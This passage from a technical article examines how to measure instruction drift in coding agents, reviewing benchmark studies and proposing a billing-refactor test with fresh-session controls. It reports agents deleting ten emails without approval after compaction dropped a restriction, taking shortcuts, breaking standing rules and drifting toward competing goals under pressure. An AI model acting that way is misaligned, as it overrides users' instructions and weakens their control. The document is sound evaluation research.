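where CC(f) is roughly the number of separate paths through the function and SLOC(f) is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, and three functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 67%.

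Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 Python repositories used for comparison, where it rose in 53% of cases. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut erosion in GPT-5.5's code from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such prompts generally did not stop code quality from declining from one checkpoint to the next.

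Correctness also declined as the problems progressed, with the pass rate for core features falling from 64.6% to 35.5%. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The agents' poor early designs may have caused the decline, or the later requirements may have been harder. Starting agents at the same late checkpoint with a clean program written by someone else would help separate the two explanations.

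The benchmark does not measure whether agents become worse at following instructions over time. Each checkpoint starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent's context contains no instructions from previous checkpoints that it could stop following. Even with the prompt about bad habits, rising erosion does not show drift, because the measure covers all the code so far, not just the agent's latest edits.

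### One missed call site

A failed test can show what an agent left unfinished in a refactor without showing why. In one small RefactorBench task, the agent had to rename a function in FastAPI, a web framework, from `value_is_sequence` to `value_is_a_sequence`. It passed four of the five tests. The output of the fifth showed only that `dependencies/utils.py` did not import the function under its new name.

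Suppose the same thing happens in the billing service. The agent moves seven modules to the new refund function, but `subscriptions` still calls the old one. The final code would be the same after any of these runs:

| What happened during the run | Cause |
|---|---|
| The agent never searched for other uses of the old function and did not know that `subscriptions` called it | Context blindness |
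| The user said to update every call site, and the agent did so until it reached `subscriptions` | Possible instruction drift |
| The agent read the call but could not work out how to convert it | Plain inability |
| The harness rejected the edit because it left a temporary error | The harness |
| The agent reached its spending limit before it got to `subscriptions` | The limit |
| The agent deliberately kept the old function so that it could leave the call alone | A shortcut |

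A reductive rule would report the old call in all six cases, and a count of changed files would be one short in each. The trajectory can directly show a rejected edit or an exhausted budget, but the other causes are harder to identify from it. An agent that opened `subscriptions` in its second step and never returned to it might have missed the call, forgotten it or stopped following the instruction. Distinguishing these explanations requires the supplied-fact and fresh-session controls.

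## How do you turn a refactor into a test of instruction drift?

Most refactoring benchmarks grade the code only after the agent has finished, so they can't detect instruction drift. To turn a refactor into a test of drift, the tester gives the agent a few rules that apply throughout and checks them repeatedly:

1. Choose standing instructions that a program can check.
2. Cut the refactor into small, similar steps, each with an opportunity to break every rule.
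3. Reveal the steps one at a time, in an order that varies from run to run.
4. Save a copy of the repository after each step.
5. Repeat individual steps from those copies in fresh sessions, with the rules newly stated.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran the closest published experiment, with 1,650 sessions of Claude Code. An instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. After each session, a program compared the code with the original and checked the first line of every new or changed function. The three larger tasks produced about 16 functions per session, each a separate measurement of the same rule. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. However, the experiment had no fresh-session control, and McMillan notes that the results mix agents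 that never adopted the rule with agents that later stopped following it.

### Choosing the rules

A program can check several kinds of rules. *ContextCov* (2026) derives automatic checks from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The file's rules cover build commands, code style and the boundaries between parts of the program. A tester can check rules like these against the commands the agent ran, the text of the functions it changed and the list of files it edited.

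The tester also needs to know how often the agent follows the rule without being told it. In McMillan's sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so any compliance in the other sessions came from the instruction. Suppose instead that agents leave the billing service's `legacy/` folder alone in 90% of steps even without a rule. An agent that had forgotten the rule would still comply 90% of the time, so the test could detect a drop in compliance of at most ten percentage points.

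For the same reason, when the test uses an omission rule, each step should give the agent a plausible reason to edit `legacy/` and a permitted way to finish the work without editing it. An agent that has no reason to open the folder will leave it alone whether or not it remembers the rule.

The agent must not be able to pick up the rule from the code. A rule about how to import the new refund function would be a poor choice, because every converted module would contain an example for the agent to copy. Mohammadi and colleagues found that when working code demonstrated good conventions, such as storing money in whole cents, and no written standard existed, agents followed those conventions in 33% of decisions. Some of that may have been due to the models' own habits, but an agent that had lost a written rule could still appear to follow it about a third of the time.

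A good test includes both neutral rules and rules that go against the agent's habits. McMillan's comment is neutral, because an agent's habits neither favour nor oppose it. A ban on comments would probably go against habit. If an agent stops following only the rules that go against its habits, it may be reverting to those habits. If it drops neutral rules as well, it is more likely to be losing the instructions in general. *ContextCov* similarly distinguishes instructions that an agent does not attend to from those it overrides in favour of common patterns in the surrounding code.

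The tester should score each rule separately. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Mistral Large's average compliance over eight rules fell from 97% at turn 5 to 82% at turn 25. The average hides the much steeper decline in compliance with the omission rule described earlier, because all three commission rules were still at 100%.

### Cutting the refactor into steps

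Wang and colleagues describe two ways to lengthen an agent's task. Depth extension inserts more necessary steps between the existing ones, while breadth extension joins several independent tasks. Breadth extension suits a drift test better because a failure in one task does not block the next, and the tester can put the tasks in any order if they are about equally hard. To lengthen the billing refactor, the tester would add more modules of the same kind instead of making the later ones more complicated.

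The tester should reveal each module only after the agent has finished the one before. If the agent knew all eight at the start, it could write one script that converted them all and added eight changelog lines, and the tester would count one decision as eight. Mohammadi and colleagues avoided this problem the same way in a series of up to 96 small tasks. The old code should also differ from module to module, so that the agent cannot reuse its first edit unchanged.

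The tester should not comment on the rules between steps, since complaining about a missing changelog line would also remind the agent of the rule. Feedback can change results considerably. On the 20 long programming tasks in *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.7% in a single attempt, but 55.0% when it could try again with feedback from the tests.

The order of the steps has to vary because an agent may break the rule more often in some files than in others. In McMillan's refactoring task, which changed a website's sidebar, compliance in component files fell from 66% among the first three functions to 35% in the middle of the session and 24% near the end. Compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. Because the late functions included more pages and layouts, overall compliance seemed to recover even though it had not improved in component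 files.

With eight modules, eight orders are enough to put each module in each position once. The tester can choose orders in which each module also comes directly after every other module once, so that a difficult module doesn't always affect the same next module. Forty runs then cover each order five times.

The saved copies belong outside the folders the agent can read. If the tester committed each step to the repository, the agent could see in the history that `CHANGELOG.md` changed each time and be reminded of the rule.

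### Measuring compliance at each step

An opportunity is a step at which the agent could break a given rule. For each rule, compliance at step *k* is

c(k) = runs that kept the rule at step k / runs with an opportunity at step k

In some runs, the agent may have no opportunity to follow or break the instruction at a given step. If it converted `taxes` early, while working on `payments`, it has nothing to change at the later `taxes` step and so no reason to write a changelog line. Counting that step as a violation would understate compliance, and counting it as a success would overstate it.

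Testers sometimes count the runs that contain any violation instead. Like the failure rate of a refactor with many files, that number grows with the length of the task even when the agent's accuracy at each step stays the same. If an agent has a 98% chance of following a rule at each step and its errors are independent, it finishes 50 steps without a violation in only 36% of runs (0.98^50).

A different agent can produce almost the same totals while drifting.

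| | Compliance, steps 1–40 | Compliance, steps 41–50 | Average violations per run | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 98% | 98% | 1 | 36% |
| Rising error | 100% | 90% | 1 | 35% |

Neither the number of violations nor the share of clean runs separates the two agents. Plotting compliance against the step number does.

The position of the first violation doesn't reliably indicate drift either. Among McMillan's sessions with at least one omission, the median first omission came at the fourth function, but an agent with a constant compliance rate of 84% would also make its first omission by then in about half of its sessions.

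LongCLI-Bench illustrates how partial credit avoids some of the problems of an all-or-nothing score. Its tasks use codebases of more than 15,000 lines on average, and experts needed over 1,000 minutes for each task. Feng and colleagues divided each task's requirements into smaller parts and reported the percentage that the agent completed, called a step score. They also scored whether existing features still worked. An agent passes each set of tests only if its step score on that set is 100%.

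| Claude Opus 4.6 on LongCLI-Bench | Average step score | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements | 50.7% | 20.0% |
| Existing features | 99.1% | 78.3% |

In the second row, the agent broke less than 1% of what had worked before, but it broke something in more than a fifth of its runs. The step scores also separate near misses from complete failures. For the new requirements, 11.7% of runs scored at least 80% without passing, while 38.3% scored below 30%.

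A step score is still a total, so it can't show when an agent failed. Feng and colleagues infer from the many low scores that agents usually fail early, which is reasonable for tasks where each part depends on the one before. That inference would not work for standing instructions. An agent that writes changelog lines for the first four modules and then stops has drifted, and it scores 50%. An agent that forgets the first four and remembers the last four gets the same score without having drifted.

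### Running the fresh-session control

A falling compliance curve shows that the agent breaks the rule more often in later steps. Instruction drift could explain this, but seven conversions may also have made the repository harder to work in. The fresh-session control helps separate the two explanations.

When a long run has finished step 5, for example, the tester gives the request for step 6 to both that session and a fresh one. Both sessions use the same model and harness, and each works on its own copy of the repository. Before starting the fresh session, the tester deletes any notes the harness has saved from earlier sessions, since the new session could otherwise read them. The tester then gives the fresh session the standing instructions in their original words, followed by the request for step 6.

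Drift at step *k* is the difference in compliance between the two conditions:

d(k) = c_fresh(k) − c_long(k)

If an agent keeps a rule in 90% of fresh sessions and 60% of long ones, drift is 30 percentage points. If it keeps the rule in 50% of both, drift is zero, because the agent follows the rule equally poorly in both.

Drift at step 1 should be close to zero, since neither session has any history yet. A large difference there means the two conditions differ in some way the tester did not intend, such as the wording of the request.

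Drift can also be negative, meaning the agent follows the rule better in a long session than in a fresh one. The agent's earlier edits in the long session may serve as examples if they followed the rule. A fresh session lacks those examples, though the rule is nearby in its context.

Drift means that an agent first keeps an instruction and then breaks it, but the formula averages over many runs. The tester should therefore also report how many late violations came from runs that had kept the instruction earlier. If most came from runs that had broken it since step 1, even a large d(k) would mainly reflect something else, such as agents copying their first mistake.

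A tester needs about 140 runs in each condition to reliably detect a difference between 95% and 85% compliance. Running the control at three steps instead of all eight cuts the extra sessions by more than half, and the first, middle and last steps are usually enough to show whether compliance is falling.

### The billing refactor, step by step

In this version of the billing task, the tester has already written the shared function `calculate_refund` and checked its fee and rounding. The agent doesn't have to find any facts, so a violation is unlikely to come from context blindness. In the first message, the user describes the function, explains that they will name one module at a time, and states three rules.

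| Rule | Type | The agent keeps it if |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line to `CHANGELOG.md` for each module you change | Commission, neutral | The file has a new line naming this step's module |
| Run the module's tests before you edit it | Commission, probably against habit | The test command comes before the first edit in the trajectory |
| Do not change anything in `legacy/` | Omission, with a temptation | The agent made no edit there during the step, including edits it later undid |

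Each module has its own old function for refunds, and `legacy/` contains a copy of each one for customers on old contracts. When the user asks the agent to replace `tax_back` in `taxes`, a search for `tax_back` finds both versions. The agent can finish the step correctly by changing only the one in `taxes`, but if it replaces every match, it breaks the rule. A pilot without the rules would show how often agents replace every match.

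The next table shows an invented run in one of the eight orders.

| Step | Module | Function to replace | Changelog line added | Tests run first | `legacy/` unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `credits` | `unused_credit` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | `reports` | `refund_total` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | `invoices` | `invoice_credit` | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | `taxes` | `tax_back` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
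| 5 | `payments` | `reverse_payment` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | `refunds` | `refund_due` | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | `discounts` | `discount_back` | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | `subscriptions` | `unused_days` | No | Yes | Yes |

The missing changelog lines look like drift, since the agent added five and then stopped. The missed test run at step 3 looks more like an occasional slip, because the agent followed that rule at every later step. The edit to `legacy/` at step 7 could be either, or something about `discounts` might make that mistake easy. One run isn't enough to confirm any of these explanations.

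Suppose the tester completes 40 long runs, and the results for the changelog rule are as follows.

| Step | Runs with an opportunity | Compliance, long session | Compliance, fresh session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 3 | 40 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 6 | 36 | 75% | 92% | 17 points |
| 8 | 30 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The difference at step 3 is too small to distinguish from chance. At step 8, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 51 points. The agent has almost certainly drifted, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Compliance in the fresh sessions fell by only five points between the first and last steps, which suggests changes in the repository explain little of the decline.

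### When runs stop early

Ten of the 40 runs in this example had no opportunity at step 8. Suppose all ten ended before reaching that step. If those agents would have broken the rule, the remaining 30 runs overstate compliance. Eighteen of the 30 kept the rule, so the tester can report that compliance across all 40 would have been 45% if every missing run had broken it and 70% if every missing run had kept it.

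This problem affects the drift estimate less. Each fresh session starts from the repository of a run that reached step 8, so both conditions leave out the same runs. The estimate still applies only to runs that reach step 8, which matters when a tester compares models.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in when models fail. The benchmark has 26 tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds. The agent works in the same session and workspace throughout, and tests after each round check the new requirements and all the earlier ones that still apply. The run ends at the first failed round, and every later round scores zero. Among the weakest agents, 57.4% of failures came in the first fifth of the rounds, compared with 14.4% among the strongest. Many of the weaker agents never reached the later rounds that might have exposed other kinds of failure.

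The score fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. Because a run ends at its first failure, the score would fall even if the failure rate were constant. On average, each round's score was 76% of the previous round's between rounds 1 and 3, 89% between rounds 3 and 5, and 82% between rounds 5 and 10. These ratios don't steadily decline, so the falling score is not evidence that failures became more likely. The calculation is rough, because fewer tasks have later rounds and the score counts the best of four attempts.

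Shen and colleagues chose this rule because new instructions are hard to interpret once the program no longer meets the old ones. A drift test with independent steps should continue after a failure, because a missing changelog line or a failed conversion of `payments` doesn't prevent the agent from converting `taxes`. It also helps to give each step its own action limit, so that an agent stuck on one module can't use up the actions meant for the rest.

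### Errors inherited from earlier steps

The check should compare the repository at the end of each step with the copy from the end of the previous step. If it compares each step with the original repository instead, it will report an edit made to `legacy/payments.py` at step 5 several times, even if the agent never touches the folder again.

Earlier mistakes can also make later work harder. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish forgetting a constraint from accumulating errors during a task, and note that one failed run can show both. In the billing refactor, the agent might damage a shared test helper at step 2 and then be unable to run the tests for `refunds` before editing at step 6, even though it remembers the rule. The fresh-session control starts with the same damaged helper, so it will fail too, and the tester won't mistake the damage for drift.

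In EvoCode-Bench, Shen and colleagues supplemented the continuous runs by testing each round separately, starting from a workspace in which the reference solution had completed all the earlier rounds. Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on the separate rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on separate rounds, 78.9%, but came third in continuous runs, with 44.0%. The clean start helped more as the task went on. When agents started from the reference code, they solved 15.0% of the failures from round 1 and more than 80% of those from after round 12.

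This gap does not measure drift, because the separate rounds remove both the long session and the code that the agent itself had written. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the state of the agent's workspace. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a third condition in which a fresh session continues from the agent's own code. Comparing that condition with the continuous run would measure the effect of the long session, and comparing it with the separate rounds, which start from reference code, would measure the effect of the inherited code. The ending rule also complicates the comparison, since a continuous run scores zero in rounds it never attempted.

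### When an agent copies its own mistake

Once an agent skips a changelog line, its conversation contains an example of a finished step without one, which it may then copy. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents drift under pressure from what is already in their context, and recommends monitoring that context when several agents work on a long task. If a coding agent imitates itself this way, one random slip could start a long series of violations.

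Comparing compliance before and after the first violation is misleading, because compliance before it is 100% by definition. In McMillan's sessions, compliance after the first omission was 55.0%, but an agent that followed the rule in a constant 55% of functions, without drifting, would produce the same figure. Runs with violations also tend to be the ones in which the agent followed the rule less well from the start. The 55.0% does show that agents had not simply abandoned the rule after first omitting it.

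To test whether an agent imitates its own earlier violations, the tester can plant the first one. They start with a long run in which the agent has followed the changelog rule for five steps, and make two copies of its conversation and repository. In one copy, they delete the changelog line from step 5 and the action that added it. In the other, they delete something of similar length that is unrelated to the rules. They then continue both copies with step 6. The copies are otherwise the same, so if compliance is lower in the first copy over many such pairs, the planted violation caused the difference.

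This requires a harness that lets the tester edit the conversation. Where that isn't possible, the tester can still change the repository. One fresh session starts from the repository as the agent left it, with two changelog lines missing, and another starts after the tester has added them. A difference between these sessions would show that the files influence the agent even without the earlier conversation. If both fresh sessions perform equally well but the long session does worse, the conversation is more likely to be the cause.

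## Does a long session by itself make agents break instructions?

Session length alone doesn't explain instruction drift well. In one experiment, an agent followed sixteen rules through as many as 96 tasks. In another, with much shorter conversations, a model was breaking a simple formatting rule in two thirds of trials by the sixteenth turn. The rule, the model and the content of the session all seem to matter more than its length. But the harness may compact the conversation more often in a long session, and compaction can delete an instruction.

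"Long" can mean several things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, and whether information from one step is still available later. A drift test should record how many steps the agent has taken, how many tokens are in its context, and whether the rule is still in that context.

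### Sixteen rules and 96 tasks

Mohammadi and colleagues stated sixteen engineering rules once, in a document, and then gave an agent a series of unrelated programming tasks. Sessions had 24, 48 or 96 tasks, and the longest reached about 140,000 tokens. A program checked every file the agent produced against each rule. The researchers also counted how often the agent reopened the document, because an agent that looked up the rules before each task could comply without retaining them. In seven trials, the agent broke no rule and never reopened the document.

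Seven trials are too few to show that violations are rare. Let *p* be the true share of sessions that contain at least one violation. The chance of seeing none in seven independent sessions is (1 − p)^7, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35.

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with violations in up to about 35% of sessions. The limit is higher for the longest sessions alone, at 63% if three of the seven had 96 tasks.

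The result is more informative about small, steady errors. The seven sessions contained at least 264 tasks. An agent with an independent 2% chance of a slip at each task would have less than a 1% chance of finishing all 264 without a slip. Real violations may not be independent, though. An agent that lost a rule at task 30 would probably break it at task 31 too, so a few bad sessions could contain most of the violations, and a sample of seven could easily include none of those sessions.

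The agent's own work may also have helped. Every file it wrote followed the rules, so later in the session it had dozens of correct examples to imitate.

### Moving a fact further away

In a separate experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues put a secret integer in the prompt, followed by irrelevant text and then an instruction that required the integer. They varied only the amount of irrelevant text.

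| Model | Setting | Solved without the integer | Solved with it, at each distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Agent with tools | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 128,000 characters |
| DeepSeek | One prompt, no tools | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 200,000 characters |
| Qwen | One prompt, no tools | 2 of 192 | 192 of 192 | 200,000 characters |

Distance made no difference, but the test could have missed a small effect, because a perfect score of 24 out of 24 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%. A harder version that required arithmetic on the integer lowered Qwen's success rate to between 8% and 19%. On that version, Qwen did best with 32,000 characters of irrelevant text, not with none.

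This experiment is weaker evidence about standing instructions than about facts. The final instruction called for the integer, so the model had a reason to look for it. In the billing service, a request to convert `taxes` does not mention the changelog. A model that retrieves requested values perfectly could still fail to apply a rule that the current request doesn't mention.

### A rule that failed by turn 16

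*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, by Yeran Gamage, seems to show the opposite. In its 4,416 trials, 12 models had a scripted conversation about a failing web application, using tools that returned prepared output. At turn 2, the model read a document with eight formatting rules, three commission and five omission. The user asked for an incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, and otherwise only told the model to continue after turn 5. A program checked the report against all eight rules.

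Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number in 100% of trials at both turns. Only four models, with about 1,440 trials in total, have separate scores for each rule. The table shows how often these models obeyed the ban on bullet points when the researcher added no extra text to the conversation.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
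|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron broke omission rules significantly more often than commission rules. Gemma did not.

Every trial ended with the same request, so the turn-5 trials work much like a fresh-session control. Measured against them, Mistral's drift at turn 16 is 40 percentage points. With 30 trials at each turn, the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 63 points, so the decline is real but its size is uncertain. The study did not adjust for report length, which may explain some of the decline. A model that has investigated for longer may write a longer report, which gives it more places to use a bullet point.

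### What the added text did

To test whether a fuller context makes models break rules, Gamage repeated the trials with descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50%, and Qwen's from 60% to 10%. By turn 25, Mistral's compliance was 20% with or without the descriptions. In these two models, the extra text mostly lowered compliance from the start instead of making it fall faster.

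Either the amount of text or its content could have caused this. A third set of trials used 20 descriptions of monitoring tools, which had a similar structure but were unrelated to cloud operations. The cloud tools had raised the share of reports that broke at least one rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 7.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. The monitoring tools reproduced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, although their descriptions were about 29% longer on average. In these models, the content of the text mattered more than its length.

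Neither model is among the four with separate scores for each rule, so this control doesn't explain Mistral's decline. The study also found that failures rose with the number of tokens but not turns. The cloud tools added both length and content, so their effects can't be separated using that correlation.

Comparing the two studies suggests that the number of tokens alone doesn't decide whether a model follows its rules. Gamage's conversations reached about 35,000 tokens at most, a quarter of the length of Mohammadi and colleagues' longest session. Yet with the added tools, Qwen broke the bullet-point ban in 90% of trials at turn 5, when the context averaged about 12,600 tokens. If only the number of tokens mattered, the agent with 140,000 tokens should have done much worse.

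### Why the results differ

In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code had to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. The experiment helps explain the conflict because it involved real code edits and measured a decline in compliance.

| | Mohammadi and colleagues | Gamage | McMillan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Up to 96 small programming tasks | A scripted investigation and a report | One programming task per session |
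| Typical or greatest length | About 140,000 tokens at most | About 35,000 tokens at most | 14 turns (median) |
| Rules | 16 engineering rules | 8 formatting rules | 1 comment in every function |
| Early compliance | 100% | 60–100% with the bullet-point ban | 83–84% in tasks with about one function |
| Later change | None | A fall in three of four models | A fall in two of three longer tasks |

Gamage argues that omission rules fade while commission rules persist, but the individual results only partly support this. Without the added tools, all four models kept the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87% of trials at every turn. Compliance with a ban on code blocks declined clearly in only one model, Mistral, from 100% to 53%. Qwen broke one commission rule more than half the time at every turn. Compliance with McMillan's rule, which is also a commission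 rule, fell.

Bullet points suit an incident report better than the first person does, so a model might avoid "I" out of habit even if it had lost the rule against it. The study had no trials without the rules to check this. Habit can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents had no particular reason to avoid McMillan's comment.

A model may also copy its own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model another example of following that rule, but a reply without bullet points is a much less obvious example of following the rule against them. Gamage acknowledges that this could explain part of the difference and suggests testing models late in a conversation whose earlier replies are all correct.

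Gemma's results show that a rule can fail in one model and hold in another under the same conditions. For the other eight models, the study gives only the share of reports that broke at least one rule. Without added tools, that share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 in Llama 3.3 70B, and from 16% to 27% in Claude Sonnet 4. It fell from 10% to 3% in GPT-4.1 and was 100% throughout in GPT-4o-mini. All 12 models are older than the current leading ones, so these figures don't show how a new model would behave.

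Compliance can decline in real coding tasks as well as in scripted conversations and with formatting rules. In McMillan's experiment, the odds of compliance fell by 4.5% with each additional function in the sidebar refactor and by 16.9% in a task to build an analytics page. In component files for the analytics page, compliance fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% late in the session. A task to add a login system showed no overall trend. The average decline also appeared in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6. However, McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

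Imperfect compliance at the start does not explain every decline. Agents left out McMillan's comment in about one in six functions even when the task needed only one function or so. But Mistral's compliance with the code-block ban began at 100%, and compliance in the analytics components at 98%, and both fell steeply. Mohammadi and colleagues' agent and Gemma also began at 100%, and stayed there.

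The size of each request could also matter. Mohammadi and colleagues' agent received one small task at a time, while McMillan's agents wrote about 16 functions in response to a single request. Each new request might lead the model to apply its instructions again. A tester could check this by asking for the same 16 functions once in a single request and once in 16 separate requests.

### When compaction removes the rule

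In the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues and by Gamage, the rules stayed in the model's context throughout. Compaction creates a different problem, because the summary that replaces the conversation may leave a rule out. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes Gamage's results to rules that lose influence in a long context, and its own results to rules that compaction deletes.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed at first. When its context was compacted, the summary omitted that restriction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The user then told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails without approval. This meets the definition of instruction drift, but the agent could no longer see the instruction, so the failure is weak evidence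 of how well the model follows instructions it can see.

The loss can build up over several compactions. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, each compaction after the first works from an earlier one's output and can only discard more. A rule that one summary omits won't return unless the agent finds it elsewhere.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran agents in OpenCode on tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message stated three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A language model then checked every summary for these rules.

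On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the prompt for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These differences may make the rise look larger than it is. Only runs with many compactions contribute to the later averages, and at the lowest setting the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. If those two models produced most of the late summaries, the average would rise even if each model's losses stayed constant.

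The researchers also extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them. The table adds examples from the billing service.

| Kind of instruction | Lost in the next summary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% | Convert each module to the shared refund function |
| How to work | 35.9% | Run a module's tests before editing it |
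| What to leave alone | 36.8% | Do not change `legacy/` |

The rules most useful in a drift test are therefore the ones that compaction most often deletes. If each compaction independently removed 37% of the remaining rules of this kind, about 25% would be left after three. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries keep what the agent needs to continue the task, while rules about how to do it are easier to leave out. An agent can also reread the files to recover much of what it is building, but it can't recover a deleted rule that appeared only in the conversation.

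An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. In the ProgramBench runs, agents began breaking rules before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why they started. The researchers note that breaking a rule could even cause its loss, because an agent that is already breaking it has little reason to repeat it in a summary. The real sessions show which instructions disappeared, but not whether the agents later disobeyed them.

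A final score is unlikely to reveal that compaction dropped an instruction. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task performance barely changed as the researchers varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A tester should instead save every summary and check it for each standing instruction. To measure the effect of a missing rule, the tester can continue two copies of the session from just after compaction and restore the rule in one, as in the test of whether an agent copies its own mistakes.

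The tester can also separate compaction from length by changing the token threshold at which the harness compacts. A low threshold triggers compaction even in a short session, while a high one can let a long session finish without it. Mohammadi and colleagues' sessions, at about 140,000 tokens, would not have reached even the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues used.

### Testing a session without disturbing it

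*ContextEcho* offers a way to test an agent repeatedly during a long session without affecting the session itself. Its corpus contains 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex, 48 of them software engineering, with between 28 and 2,484 user turns each. The method, called snapshot-then-probe, has four steps:

1. Copy the conversation as it stood at a chosen point.
2. Ask the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it prefers.
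3. Ask the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns.
4. Score both answers and discard the copy.

The score, from 0 to 3, measures how closely the answer keeps to the usual manner of an AI assistant, for example by saying that it has no personal preferences. The shift in manner is the difference in score between the two conditions. In one long session, the shift was at least 0.30 points for 17 of 23 models. It reached 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1.

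The shift did not grow with session length. Across the corpus, it was present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly after that. Parts of unrelated sessions, or of the same session in shuffled order, produced similar shifts. The average score changed by only 0.03 points across 169 compactions. Real coding work in the context therefore seems to change the model's manner, whatever the length of the session. The average shift was 0.165 points with the main judge, but the size of the effect is doubtful because the five judges disagreed about whether the average was above or below zero.

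None of this measures whether agents follow a standing instruction, since naming a favourite language breaks no rule. A side experiment came closer by asking for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting. Four Anthropic models broke this instruction more often after the real session than after filler, though newer models often complied almost every time. But the user gave the instruction together with the question, so the experiment didn't test whether models still follow an instruction from earlier in the session.

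The same method could test drift directly. In the billing service, the tester could set aside a ninth module, `vouchers`, and ask for its conversion in copies of the session taken after steps 1, 3, 6 and 8. Because the module never changes, a fall in changelog compliance can't come from harder work. The tester would repeat the request in a fresh session and in one padded with filler, with the standing instructions at the start of both, and every version would use the same copy of the repository. The drift then splits into two parts:

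c_fresh − c_long = (c_fresh − c_filler) + (c_filler − c_long)

The first bracket is the effect of length, and the second is the effect of the session's content. Suppose the agent adds the changelog line in 90% of fresh sessions, 88% of padded sessions and 60% of real long sessions. Length would then account for 2 of the 30 points of drift, and content for the other 28.

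## Do outside pressure, more rules or late requirements make agents break instructions?

Outside pressure can make an agent break an instruction it followed earlier, and one experiment with coding agents measured this request by request. The evidence about more rules and late requirements is less direct. The main experiments on both found that agents produced worse programs, but they scored only the finished code, and an agent can write a worse program without breaking an instruction it had been following.

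Researchers call these effects "drift", "decay" and "loss", which makes them sound more alike than they are. For example, a score that falls as the number of rules grows doesn't show whether agents get worse as they work.

### Pressure towards a competing goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave the agent one goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent also received news and emails with arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an order to switch goals.

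To measure drift, the researchers subtracted the share of available money that an agent put into suitable stocks under pressure from the share in a run without pressure. If the agent invested 80% suitably without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions.

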